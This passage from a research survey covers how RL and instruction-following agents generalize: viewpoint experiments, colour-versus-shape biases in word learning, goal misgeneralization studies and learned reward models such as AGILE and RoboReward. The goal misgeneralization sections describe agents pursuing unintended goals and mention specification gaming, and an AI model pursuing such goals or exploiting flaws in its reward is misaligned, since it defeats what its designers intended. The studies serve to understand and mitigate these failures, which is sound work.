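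### Later tests of viewpoint

In *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) changed the view in four two-dimensional video games. They centred the image on the player's character, rotated it so that the character always faced up, cropped it to the character's surroundings, or combined these changes. The games have no written instructions, so the test is whether an agent can win levels it has not seen before. The table gives the percentage of new levels won, averaged over three agents.

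| View | Simple Zelda | Zelda | Solarfox | Boulderdash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.0 | 0.4 | 49.0 | 0.0 |
| Rotated | 70.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Centred | 3.8 | 1.0 | 86.1 | 0.2 |
| Centred and rotated | 49.0 | 0.9 | 55.1 | 0.0 |
| Centred and cropped | 14.9 | 5.2 | 90.7 | 0.8 |
| Centred, rotated and cropped | 62.9 | 22.0 | 86.4 | 1.0 |

Centring alone made a large difference only in Solarfox, where the player must collect diamonds while avoiding bullets and the edges of the map. In Zelda, agents needed all three changes to win even 22% of new levels. In Boulderdash, no view helped much, but those agents had not learned the training levels well either.

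Cropping helped in Zelda, but Hill's agents did as well with the whole room in view. One possible reason is that Ye's agents trained on only five levels, and a full image makes it easy to recognize each level and repeat a memorized route. A cropped image shows pieces of a level that are more likely to recur elsewhere.

Simple Zelda is a special case because the key and door were always to the left of the character in training and always to the right in the test. Agents with a fixed view won every training level and no test levels because they had learned to go left. Rotating the image helped partly because the character started each game facing a random direction, so the key could appear on any side of the image. The benefit may have come from these more varied training images. In early experiments, rotation was not enough because the agents could tell which way was left from the pixels of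 the rotated character, so Ye and colleagues had to replace the character with a plain square.

The test by Hsu and colleagues is closer to Hill's putting task, although it also has no language. They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a cube, using either a camera on its hand or a fixed camera that showed the whole scene. They then changed the table's height, its texture or the other objects on it. With reinforcement learning, agents using the hand camera succeeded 94.7% of the time on average under these changes, compared with 46.6% for those using the fixed camera. Part of this gap reflects a difference in learning rather than generalization, because the fixed-camera agent barely learned to pick up the cube in training when there were distractors.

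The real-robot experiment doesn't have this problem. Hsu and colleagues trained a robot to grasp a sponge from 360 demonstrations. Under the training conditions, it succeeded 85% of the time with either the hand camera or the fixed camera. Under changed conditions, it succeeded 52% of the time with the hand camera and 20% with the fixed one.

The hand camera lost its advantage in two simulated tasks where the target started out of its view. The agent with only a hand camera did worse there than the one with a fixed camera, in both training and testing. Using both cameras solved this problem but could harm generalization in other tasks, because the agent could again rely on details in the fixed camera's image. Hsu and colleagues therefore limited how much information the network could take from the fixed camera. Over six tasks with new object positions, this raised average success to 84.4%,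 compared with 67.4% for both cameras without the limit, 69.6% for the hand camera alone and 55.6% for the fixed camera alone.

These experiments, with different networks, tasks and training methods, support the general idea that an agent-centred view can help, but they are not replications of Hill's result on new verb-object combinations. A hand camera also shows less of the scene, so Hsu's comparison doesn't separate the effects of centring the view and hiding part of the scene, whereas Hill's large window did.

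Some designers already treat the benefit of an egocentric view as established. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022), a study of people and agents playing a grid game together, gave the agents egocentric images for this reason. The human players got a fixed view because some players in pilot tests found the moving image confusing.

### A still image against a moving agent

An agent in a 3D room also sees many different images of the same objects. Hill and colleagues tested the effect of this by turning the colour-shape task into a classification problem. They trained a network to answer "left" or "right" from the first image of an episode and the instruction. This classifier had the same design as the agent except for the final layer. The agent started from the same view but could walk up to the objects.

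| | Training pairs | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with one image | 0.95 | 0.80 ± 0.05 |
| Moving agent | 1.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |

The difference on held-out pairs is too large to be due to chance (t = 8.61). The 3D agents scored 0.97 on this task, instead of 1.00, in the comparison with the grid, but t is still about 5.9 with the lower figure. The classifier's score of 0.80 is close to the 0.75 expected from reading only one of the two words, so it may have been ignoring part of many new phrases.

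Hill and colleagues describe the agent's experience as an implicit form of data augmentation, the practice of training a network on altered copies of its images, usually shifted, cropped or recoloured. A moving agent gets similar variety because it sees the same red ball at different sizes, angles and positions while the instruction stays the same. This gives the network less opportunity to tie "red" to some detail of one view.

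However, the comparison changes several other things:

- **Distance:** The agent sees the objects up close before it chooses, while the classifier sees them only from the starting point. Hill and colleagues suggest that this explains the classifier's lower training score, and it could also have made new pairs harder.
- **Amount of data:** They matched the instructions, not the number of images. An episode of 20 steps gives the agent 20 images, and the classifier gets one.
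- **Training signal:** The agent learns from rewards and the classifier from correct answers.
- **Looks during the test:** The agent can also look repeatedly at test time and correct a wrong first impression.

Repeated looks could make the agent more accurate even if what it had learned were no better. If the agent were right 80% of the time from a single look and its errors were independent, a majority vote over three looks would be right about 90% of the time, and over five looks about 94%. Successive images of the same objects are too similar for the errors to be independent, so the real benefit would be smaller.

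A fairer test would be to train the classifier on images from every step of the agent's episodes, then test it on first images only. A score near 1.00 would show that varied images are enough, even if the network doesn't control the movement. If the score stayed near 0.80, the agent's advantage would probably come from getting closer or looking again during the test.

Research on robots suggests that images can supply useful variety without any movement by the agent. *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025) used large collections of static images to make robot policies less sensitive to changes in the scene. When the camera perspective changed, a policy succeeded 27% of the time with images from 100 environments and 43% with images from 10,000, so a 16-point gain took 100 times as many environments. Increasing the number of altered images for each situation from five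 to 20 also raised success from 38% to 48%.

Movement doesn't guarantee generalization either. *The Neverwhere Visual Parkour Benchmark Suite* (2026) describes a robot that crosses obstacles using camera images. A single policy, trained on the combined scenes from all the tasks, succeeded about 85% of the time in those scenes, but its performance dropped by 30% in new ones. The robot's view changed throughout every run, but there were still too few training scenes.

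The layout of the scenes also has to vary. *CaPtain* (2026) describes models that control a robot by writing code, including the coordinates of objects in the camera image. In an early version of the training data, each object's position barely varied, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 centimetres. The models learned to predict the coordinates from the task alone, and replacing the image did not change their predictions. The researchers then spread the objects out to a standard deviation of about 15 centimetres, mixed the tasks, and varied the lighting, camera position and materials during reinforcement learning. The resulting model located objects from the current image. More views of the original layouts might not have helped, because the model could still have succeeded without using the image.

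### Removing the language

Instructions might help an agent generalize. An agent given the instructions "red square" and "red circle" has a reason to group red objects that otherwise look different. Hill and colleagues tested this with a grid task that an agent could do with or without words.

The room contained eight objects, four of one colour and shape and four of another. The two types differed in either colour or shape, but not both. In each episode, one type was correct, and the agent received a reward of 1 for every correct object it collected. Collecting a wrong object ended the episode. With an instruction such as "red square", the agent could earn all four rewards every time. Without one, it had to guess the first object and, if the guess was correct, collect the rest of that type. Its best possible average reward was 2, with four rewards in half of the episodes and none in the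 rest.

The agents were trained on half the colour-shape combinations and tested on the other half. Hill and colleagues counted only the episodes in which the agent's first object was correct, to make the comparison fair.

| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| With language | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Without language | 0.93 | 0.87 |

The agents without language did almost as well on new combinations. Hill and colleagues conclude that language is probably not a large factor in their results and certainly not a necessary one, but they call the analysis inconclusive.

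This caution is reasonable because, after the first reward, an agent without language only has to find more objects that look the same. It can match whole objects without separating colour from shape, so its success doesn't show that it has learned either property as a reusable part. The agent with language could use the same method, since both agents received their last reward as an input.

Counting only episodes with a correct first object also removes most of the cases in which an agent misunderstood its instruction. If it read "red square" and went to a red circle, the episode didn't count. The score of 0.88 therefore mostly measures how well the agent continued after a correct start. A more informative test would compare how well the two agents learned a later task that required colour and shape separately, such as collecting red objects of any shape.

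## What a word attaches to when training leaves it ambiguous

Suppose an agent learns the made-up word "dax" by earning a reward for going to a black pencil, and never sees any other pencil or anything else black. "Dax" could mean black, pencil or the combination of the two. The agent would earn the same reward in every training episode under all three readings, so the reward does not favour any of them. The red hat experiments avoided this ambiguity because "red" applied to many shapes and "hat" to many colours during training. With "dax", the reading the agent learns depends on the network, what else it has learned and chance.

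*Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett et al., 2017) traces the problem to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who imagined a linguist listening to an unfamiliar language. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The word could mean rabbit, animal, white thing or that particular rabbit, and one example isn't enough to tell which. Psychologists later looked for biases that help children rule out most of the possibilities. One is the shape bias, a tendency to assume a new word refers to an object's shape rather than its colour, size or texture.

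### The "dax" experiment

Hill, Clark and colleagues adapted a 1988 test of children's shape bias for the agent in their word-learning study. The agent learned colour words from objects of any shape and shape words from objects of any colour. It also learned ambiguous words such as "dax", each of which always referred to one combination of colour and shape. Neither that colour nor that shape appeared in any other context.

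From time to time, the researchers paused learning and gave the agent the instruction "dax" in a room with a blue pencil and a black fork. The agent had never seen the color blue or a fork in training. Each object matched the original in one property and was new in the other, so the agent couldn't choose by avoiding whatever was unfamiliar. The researchers scored each choice of the pencil +10 and each choice of the fork −10, then averaged the scores over 1,000 episodes. An average of 0 means no preference, and −4 means the agent chose the fork 70% of the time, provided it always chose something.

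They repeated this with three sets of ordinary words:

| Colour words taught | Shape words taught | Result on ambiguous words |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | Strong colour bias |
| 8 | 8 | Colour bias |
| 0 | 20 | Shape bias |

An agent that has only ever needed colour will naturally treat a new word as a colour. The second result is more informative, because the agent had practised colour words and shape words equally and still went to the black fork. Hill, Clark and colleagues suggest that the network receives colour directly, as the red, green and blue values of each pixel, but has to work out shape from patterns across many pixels, so learning to use colour is the quicker way to earn more reward.

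According to the paper, the agent needed a larger set of shape words, and no colour words, to develop a notable shape bias. But the paper gives no results for eight shape words alone, or for 20 shape words alongside some colour words. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of vocabulary size from the effect of having no colour words.

### The disagreement with Ritter and colleagues

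Ritter and colleagues had found the opposite bias, towards shape, in Inception, a convolutional network trained to classify photographs from ImageNet. They showed it an object, such as a silver tuning fork, and two labelled alternatives, one with the same shape (a black tuning fork) and one with the same colour (a silver guitar capo). The object got the label of whichever alternative the network encoded more similarly. This was the shape match in 68% of trials with photographs from a psychology laboratory and 97% of trials with photographs from the internet.

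Hill, Clark and colleagues argue that the shape bias came from ImageNet, which has many more categories based on shape than on colour, and not from the convolutional design. Their own agent also had a convolutional network, and its bias changed with the words they taught it. Ritter and colleagues attribute the bias partly to the labels in ImageNet and partly to how the architecture extracts patterns from them, so the two groups differ mainly in emphasis.

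Ritter's measurements during training give some support to the view that the shape bias is learned. At the start of training, the networks chose the shape match 45% of the time on the laboratory photographs and 59% on the others, which is close to no preference. By the end, the averages were 63% and 96%. However, these measurements can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the network's design, because the networks were learning from ImageNet throughout. Separating the two would require training the same network on images with as many colour categories as shape categories.

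The averages also hide differences between networks. Ritter and colleagues trained 15 copies that differed only in their random starting weights. The copies classified ImageNet photographs almost equally well, but their shape bias on the laboratory set varied with a standard deviation of about five points. Shape bias had no significant correlation with accuracy, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed which copies relied more on shape.

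### The same ambiguity without words

This kind of ambiguity is one cause of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Di Langosco et al., 2022) gave the first explicit demonstrations and distinguished the problem from a failure of ability, in which the agent does nothing sensible. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) points out that goal misgeneralization can happen even when the designer has specified the goal correctly, so it differs from specification gaming, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the specification.

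The "dax" agent doesn't quite fit the definition, since nobody had decided what "dax" should mean. If the designer had meant "pencil", walking straight to the black fork would have been goal misgeneralization. The agent would have relied on a shortcut, a cue that predicts success in training but is not what the instruction means.

Di Langosco and colleagues studied a similar choice in agents that receive no instructions. They trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red line. The agents generally went to the gem. If the designer wanted them to reach lines, the agents had learned the wrong goal. Such a mistake affects everything an agent without instructions does, whereas a mistake about "dax" matters only when the instruction contains that word.

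Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that the original comparison was uneven. The environment shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made the lines invisible about half the time but the gems only about 20% of the time. They therefore built a smaller maze with clearly visible objects in pure colours. Training took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents.

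The researchers first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many of the agents preferred the line. The trained agents were still competent, taking about four steps on average to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent that moved at random.

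The explanation lies in how images encode colour. The network receives the red, green and blue values as three separate channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and the reward doesn't favour any of these. On a black background, the choice of channel determines what the agent can detect in the test:

| Channel the agent relies on | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem |
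|---|---|---|
| Red | Detects both | Detects only the gem |
| Green | Detects only the gem | Detects both |

An agent that relies on the green channel would choose the yellow gem over the red line because it can't detect the red line, so it might appear to prefer yellow. Given a green line instead, the same agent can detect both objects and may choose the line, so it might appear to prefer that shape. In both cases, it is relying on the green channel.

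To test this idea, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and had them choose between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly between the two colours, and many had no strong preference. This choice accounted for 56% of the variation in how often the agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the channel is a large part of the explanation but not all of it. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well.

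Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A researcher who trained five or ten agents would probably miss such an exception. The "dax" results call for similar caution because Hill, Clark and colleagues graph the best five of 16 training runs, which may hide some of the variation.

### Preferences left over from earlier training

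Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for regularities in how such agents generalize. Each agent learned to reach one object, such as a red cross, in 8 × 8 mazes. The goals came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). They trained one agent for each of the 12 combinations, then further trained a separate copy of each agent on each of the eight red or black goals, which added 96 agents for a total of 108.

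The researchers tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, which included a new colour and two new shapes. They ran 100 episodes per pair and recorded which object the agent reached first. Training had never required the agents to choose between such objects, so their choices could have been erratic.

To measure consistency, Brown and Young used Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. Each object x gets a score E(x), and the predicted probability that the agent chooses A over B is

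P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(E(A) − E(B)) / 400))

An object with a 200-point lead over another, for example, has a 76% probability of being preferred. If an agent's choices are inconsistent, as when it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can predict them well. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores identified the preferred object 89.73% of the time, so the agents' preferences were largely coherent. This figure covers a larger set of 298 agents, some of which trained with distractors.

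On average, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour, but this depended on the particular shape and colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. An agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black had the least influence, probably because the walls of the maze were also black.

Agents kept preferences they had learned from earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue things and diamonds. When two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent learned a weaker preference for the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross ended up with a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross. Psychologists call a similar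 effect in animals blocking. An animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the light already predicts the food.

### Predicting what an agent will prefer

Brown and Young's method for predicting these preferences, latent policy gradients, replaces the 4.8 million weights of the network with ten numbers, w. The value of an object x is

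V(x) = φ(x) · Sw

where φ(x) lists the object's features (1 for red and 1 for cross, say, and 0 for everything else). S is a matrix, the same for all agents, that describes how readily each feature gains value and how training on one feature affects the others. The method simulates training by adjusting w step by step to make the agent more likely to pursue its goal.

If a training stage without distractors runs until it has nothing more to gain, the result has a simple form. Scale the values so that the goal g ends with a value of 1. The value of any object x then changes by

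(1 − V(g)) × K(x, g) / K(g, g)

where V(g) is the goal's value before the stage and K(x, g) = φ(x) · SSᵀφ(g) measures how similar the two objects are. The change is largest for objects that resemble the goal. It is small if the goal already had a high value, which is how the method reproduces blocking.

With the similarities that Brown and Young estimated from their agents, and all values starting at zero, the formula gives these values for three features:

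| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| Red diamond | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

The cross shape contributes two thirds of the goal's value in the first row, while the color red contributes more than half in the second. After training on the red diamond, a red cross already has a value of 0.56 − 0.14 = 0.42, so the second stage only has to add 0.58. This is divided between red and cross, so the cross ends with 0.25 instead of 0.67. The diamond keeps almost all of its value because nothing in the second stage teaches the agent to value diamonds less. Brown and Young observed the same patterns in the real agents, although their full simulation starts slightly below zero and runs for a fixed number of steps.

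Brown and Young measured the method's error by KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the observed ones exactly. The error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for assuming all outcomes are equally likely and 0.204 for a version that considers only the last training stage. A version that includes both stages but ignores their order scored 0.153. An agent's history therefore strongly affects its preferences, but the order of events makes little difference overall. The method also made useful predictions about agents with two training stages when they had fitted it only to agents with one (0.185, compared with 0.378 for equal probabilities).

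The method assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. This suits a world of coloured shapes, but Brown and Young acknowledge that it may not suit goals with a more complex structure. They also used one network design, one learning algorithm and one random seed for each sequence of goals. Given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found, a single agent's preferences might have been different with another seed, though the averages over many agents are more reliable.

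### Why the colour and shape results differ

Brown and Young, citing Ritter and colleagues, link their agents' preference for shape to the known tendencies of convolutional networks. But Hill's agent also had a convolutional network and favoured colour, so the type of network can't be the whole explanation. Several differences between the experiments probably contributed.

The advantage for shape depends partly on which colours and shapes the researchers chose. In Brown and Young's fitted model, the cross has a strength of 8.9, the ring and the plus 6.1 each, blue 4.8, red 4.5, the diamond 3.5 and black 1.6. An experiment with only red and blue diamonds and crosses would show a smaller advantage for shape than one with black rings. "Colour against shape" is therefore too broad a description of these experiments.

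The objects also differ in how easy their shapes are to recognize. In Brown and Young's maze, every cross is the same small pattern of pixels wherever it appears. Hill's objects rotate in a 3D room and the agent sees them from different distances, so a pencil's outline keeps changing while its colour stays roughly the same. Shape should therefore be a less convenient cue in Hill's room than in the maze.

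Colour channels also complicate the comparison. A red line shares the red channel with a yellow line, so an agent that prefers the red line to the yellow gem may still be using colour. Brown and Young's red, green and blue objects largely avoid this problem because each uses a single channel.

The networks had learned different things before the test. Inception had classified photographs in which shape was usually the most useful property, and Hill's agent had learned whatever words the researchers chose. Brown and Young's agents had only one or two goals. None of these results shows that agents in general prefer colour to shape, or shape to colour.

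### Distractors that separate the properties

The most direct remedy is to train with distractors that share a feature with the target, as in the red hat task. If the distractor is sometimes a black fork and sometimes a yellow pencil, only an agent that takes "dax" to mean a black pencil earns the reward every time. If the distractors were all black forks, an agent could still succeed by taking "dax" to mean any pencil.

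Brown and Young's model shows why this works. With a goal g and a distractor d, each update to w is proportional to

(1 − p(g)) Sᵀφ(g) − p(d) Sᵀφ(d)

where p(g) and p(d) are the probabilities that the agent goes to each object. Suppose that the goal is a red cross, the distractor is a red diamond and the agent always goes to one or the other. Then p(d) equals 1 − p(g), and the two contributions from red cancel out. What remains favours the cross and counts against the diamond. Without the distractor, the same update would also have favoured red.

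This remedy requires the designer to know which properties the agent might confuse, and the informative episodes can't be too rare. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents to find cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the agents learned to go to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of the mazes. Choosing mazes with high regret (the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own) reduced that share to 1% or less, but the method still failed in some cases where informative mazes were very rare or the regret estimates were poor.

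### Other words and explanations

The "dax" experiment suggests teaching related words as another remedy. Learning twenty shape words gave the agent a shape bias, although none of them specified what "dax" meant. But this changes how the agent treats every ambiguous word, so it would help with "dax" while making mistakes more likely with a new colour word. A designer who needs the agent to learn both kinds of word would need a more specific remedy.

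One way to resolve the ambiguity is to explain the answer during training. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* with agents that had to find the odd one out among four objects in a flat grid. In training, the correct object differed from the other three in colour, shape and texture at once, so an agent could succeed using any of these properties. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, and the fourth had no unique property.

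Some of the agents also had to predict short explanations that the environment generated automatically. One kind described an object as the agent approached it, and the other explained why the agent's choice was right or wrong, for example because the object was "uniquely horizontal-striped". Each group's explanations mentioned only one property, such as texture. Every group earned the same reward for choosing the odd one out, whichever property the agent used to identify it.

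The table shows how often the agents chose the object that was unique in each property:

| Property | No explanations | Explanations of that property |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

Without explanations, the agents favoured colour, as Hill's agent did. With explanations, they mostly used whichever property the explanations mentioned, even texture, which agents rarely used without them. Each row is based on only three agents per condition, but the differences between conditions are far larger than the spread between agents.

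The explanations may work much as language prediction did for Hermann's agents, by making the network represent the property the words describe. But the explanations single out the property the designer considers relevant. The agents didn't receive the explanations as input, so they didn't need them in the test.

Lampinen and colleagues ran several controls on related odd-one-out tasks in which only one property was unique in each episode. Agents that predicted randomly chosen explanations, unrelated to the objects in the room, did no better than agents without any. Receiving explanations as input without having to predict them didn't help either. In another control, agents received an instruction such as "red" in half of the episodes and were rewarded for choosing the matching object. This didn't noticeably speed up learning of the main task. That result need not contradict the effect of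 vocabulary in the "dax" experiment, because Lampinen's control measured how quickly agents learned a difficult task, while Hill's test measured how they interpreted a word they had already learned.

Explanations also helped agents to resolve ambiguity for themselves. In another experiment, a single property determined the correct object in all four rounds of an episode, and the agent had to discover which property it was. In each of the first three rounds, it could change the colour, shape or texture of one object, then choose the resulting odd one out and see whether it earned a reward. In the last round, a different object was the odd one out for each property, and the correct choice earned ten times as much. Agents trained with explanations succeeded in 90.5% of the harder episodes, while those trained without them succeeded in 24.6%, about the rate expected from guessing among four objects.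 After training, the agents trained with explanations could identify the relevant property without being told, but the explanations had named it in every training episode.

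## Reward models that read the instruction

In most of these experiments, a programmer wrote the code that gives the reward. Writing this code is easy for "find a red ball" but much harder for "build an L-like shape from red blocks", since the L can be anywhere, face any direction and have other blocks around it. The code would have to recognize all of these scenes, and the programmer would have to write new code for every new kind of instruction.

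A reward model replaces this code with a network that learns from examples to predict whether a scene satisfies an instruction. The network's output becomes the agent's reward. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) introduced AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples), one of the first such methods to work from pixels. In AGILE, the reward model and the policy both have to learn what "red" means, and if the reward model gets it wrong, its rewards will train the policy to make the same mistake.

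### How AGILE works

AGILE's agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid, where it can pick up blocks and drop them elsewhere. The blocks come in three shapes and three colours. The reward model, which Bahdanau and colleagues call the discriminator, takes an instruction c and an image s of the grid and outputs D(c, s), its estimate of the probability that the scene satisfies the instruction.

Take the instruction "put a red circle north of a blue square", where "north of" means in the cell immediately above. The discriminator learns from two kinds of example:

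- **Positive examples** come from a fixed collection. Each pairs the instruction with an image of a finished scene, in which a red circle is directly above a blue square. The image doesn't show how to get there.
- **Negative examples** come from the agent's own recent attempts at the instruction. In one of them, the red circle might be two cells above the blue square.

Training adjusts the discriminator to reduce this loss:

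L = average of −log D(c, s) over the positives + average of −log(1 − D(c, s)) over the negatives

If the discriminator gives a correct scene 0.9, that scene contributes −log 0.9 = 0.11 to the loss. If it gives the scene with the misplaced circle 0.2, that scene contributes −log 0.8 = 0.22. Training pushes the first score towards 1 and the second towards 0.

At every step, the agent receives a reward of 1 if D(c, s) is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. It therefore does best by reaching a rewarded scene quickly and staying there until the 30-step episode ends. The policy learns from this reward through a standard actor-critic method.

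The agent and the discriminator train at the same time. Suppose the discriminator at first accepts any scene with a red circle near a blue square. The agent learns to produce such scenes, those scenes become negative examples, and the discriminator learns that being near is not enough.

### When successes count as failures

The negative examples also include the agent's correct scenes, so training wrongly lowers their scores. If the agent puts the circle directly above the square and the discriminator gives the scene 0.9, the loss is −log 0.1 = 2.30, about ten times the loss for the misplaced circle.

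A short calculation shows how far the score can fall. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the score that minimizes the loss for a given scene is

D = p / (p + q)

where p is how common the scene is among the positives and q is how common it is among the negatives. Suppose that a share f of the agent's scenes are correct and that they are as varied as those in the collection. Then q = fp and D = 1 / (1 + f). An agent that finishes after 10 of its 30 steps and stays put has f = 2/3, which gives a score of 0.6, not far above the threshold. If it always builds the pair in the same corner, q can exceed p for that scene and the score drops below 0.5. The agent then stops earning rewards for following the instruction correctly.

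To fix this, Bahdanau and colleagues rank the agent's scenes by the discriminator's score and discard the top ones, which are the most likely to be successes. They got the best results by discarding the top 75% and using the rest as negative examples. In the example above, this would discard all the correct scenes if the discriminator ranked them first. When they discarded less, agents learned faster at first but got worse after 100 to 200 million steps, probably because successes had become common enough by then that some remained among the negatives.

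Discarding so many of the top-scoring scenes hurts the reward model early in training, when most of them are near misses and therefore the most useful negative examples. Over the first 20 million steps, the reward model's false positive rate was 20% to 50%, depending on the share discarded, while its false negative rate stayed below 3%. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that these false positives helped the agent, because it could earn rewards for rough attempts before the reward model became stricter.

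### What the agents learned

The main task had 990 possible instructions about five spatial relations. AGILE's agents succeeded in 99.5% of episodes, and agents trained on the true reward with reward prediction as an auxiliary task succeeded in 99.9%. Without the auxiliary task, agents trained on the true reward learned more slowly than AGILE's.

However, this approach requires a source of examples. Agents reached 60% with 8,000 examples, about eight per instruction, but the best performance required about 130,000.

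Bahdanau and colleagues also trained AGILE on 90% of the instructions, and the agent did as well on the held-out 10% as on the others. This looks better than the "red hat" results, but the network's design already makes each word a reusable part. It has a separate module for each word, connected according to the grammar of the instruction. In the example, the module for "circle" feeds the one for "red", the module for "square" feeds the one for "blue", and the module for "north" combines the two results. A version that reads the words in order with an LSTM and applies them through FiLM reached 97.5% on the full set of instructions, but the held-out result is for the modular network.

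The held-out tasks were also less new than their wording. Every instruction has an equivalent. For example, "put a red circle north of a blue square" describes the same task as "put a blue square south of a red circle". If the researchers chose the held-out tenth of instructions at random, the agent had trained on equivalents of about nine in ten of them.

A second task had no programmed reward. The agent had to arrange blocks into one of nine patterns, such as a line, a circle or a snake, and some instructions also named a colour. About 390 million scenes would satisfy one of the 36 instructions, and AGILE trained on 100,000 of them, or about 0.03%. The researchers judged 200 final scenes by eye and found the right arrangement in 58%. The agent succeeded 92% of the time with four blocks but only 24% with eight, when four blocks of another colour were also present. In these failures, it tended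 to build towards the right pattern but could not recover once the other blocks got in the way, so the failures may come more from the policy than from the reward model.

### Whether the reward model or the policy generalizes further

Bahdanau and colleagues expected a reward model to transfer better than a policy, because it only has to recognize a finished scene, not produce one. To test this, they made all red squares immovable after training. Most instructions were still possible, since the agent could carry the other block to the red square. But the agent's success on instructions that mentioned a red square fell from 98% to 52%. They then froze the reward model and trained the policy further on its rewards, which raised success to 69.3%.

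The reward model remained useful when the policy's learned behaviour no longer worked, but the test was easy for it. A red circle above a red square looks the same whether or not the square can move, so the reward model had little new to recognize. The policy also recovered only 17 of the 46 points it had lost. Training the policy on the true reward would show how much of the remaining gap comes from errors in the reward model.

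Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, tested the same idea in 76 simulated houses, with commands such as "go to X" and "move X to Y". Their method learns a reward from demonstrations by comparing the demonstrator with an agent that is optimal for the current reward. It raises the reward for situations the demonstrator visits more often than the agent does, and lowers it for those the demonstrator visits less often. The learned rewards transferred to new houses and to new combinations of objects and places, while a policy trained directly on the commands did poorly.

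This comparison is also uneven, because the agent with a learned reward can practise in the new house, while the direct policy has to act there without practice. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that practice may be too slow or unsafe in some settings. Both studies therefore support the claim that a reward model generalizes further when the layout or physics of the world changes. On new combinations of words, AGILE's policy already matched its training performance, so there was no drop in performance for the reward model to reduce.

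Both studies simplified vision. AGILE's grid contains nine kinds of block, and Fu's network receives images in which every object is already labeled. Fu's network also multiplies the encoded command by the encoded image, much like gated attention, but using concatenation instead made no appreciable difference.

### Pretrained models as judges

Recent work on robots starts from vision-language models, which have already learned to connect words and images from internet data. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, distinguish four ways to get a reward from such a model:

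- Ask it directly whether the robot succeeded or how far it got.
- Ask it which of two recordings is better and train a reward model on its answers.
- Measure how similar its encoding of the image is to its encoding of the instruction.
- Have it write the reward code.

The first method is the closest to AGILE. A model giving plain yes-or-no answers tends to count too many failed attempts as successes, so *VLAW* (2026) counts an attempt as a success only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. AGILE uses the same kind of threshold but sets it lower.

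In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to score videos of whole episodes from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). Most robot recordings show successes, so the researchers created failures by cutting some videos short and pairing others with the wrong instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failed attempt at "clean the pot on the stove". Without these artificial failures, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

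*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) presents a reward model that estimates progress and the probability of success at each frame of a video. In a successful video of T frames, the target for progress at frame t is t/T. When the researchers pair the video with an instruction for a different task, the progress target is 0 at every frame.

These rewards can teach a real robot. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a robot policy with three sources of reward and measured its success over 20 trials per task:

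| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

In another experiment, Liang and colleagues raised a robot's success rate from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. They attribute the difference to RoboReward often giving its highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object.

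### How often the verdicts are wrong

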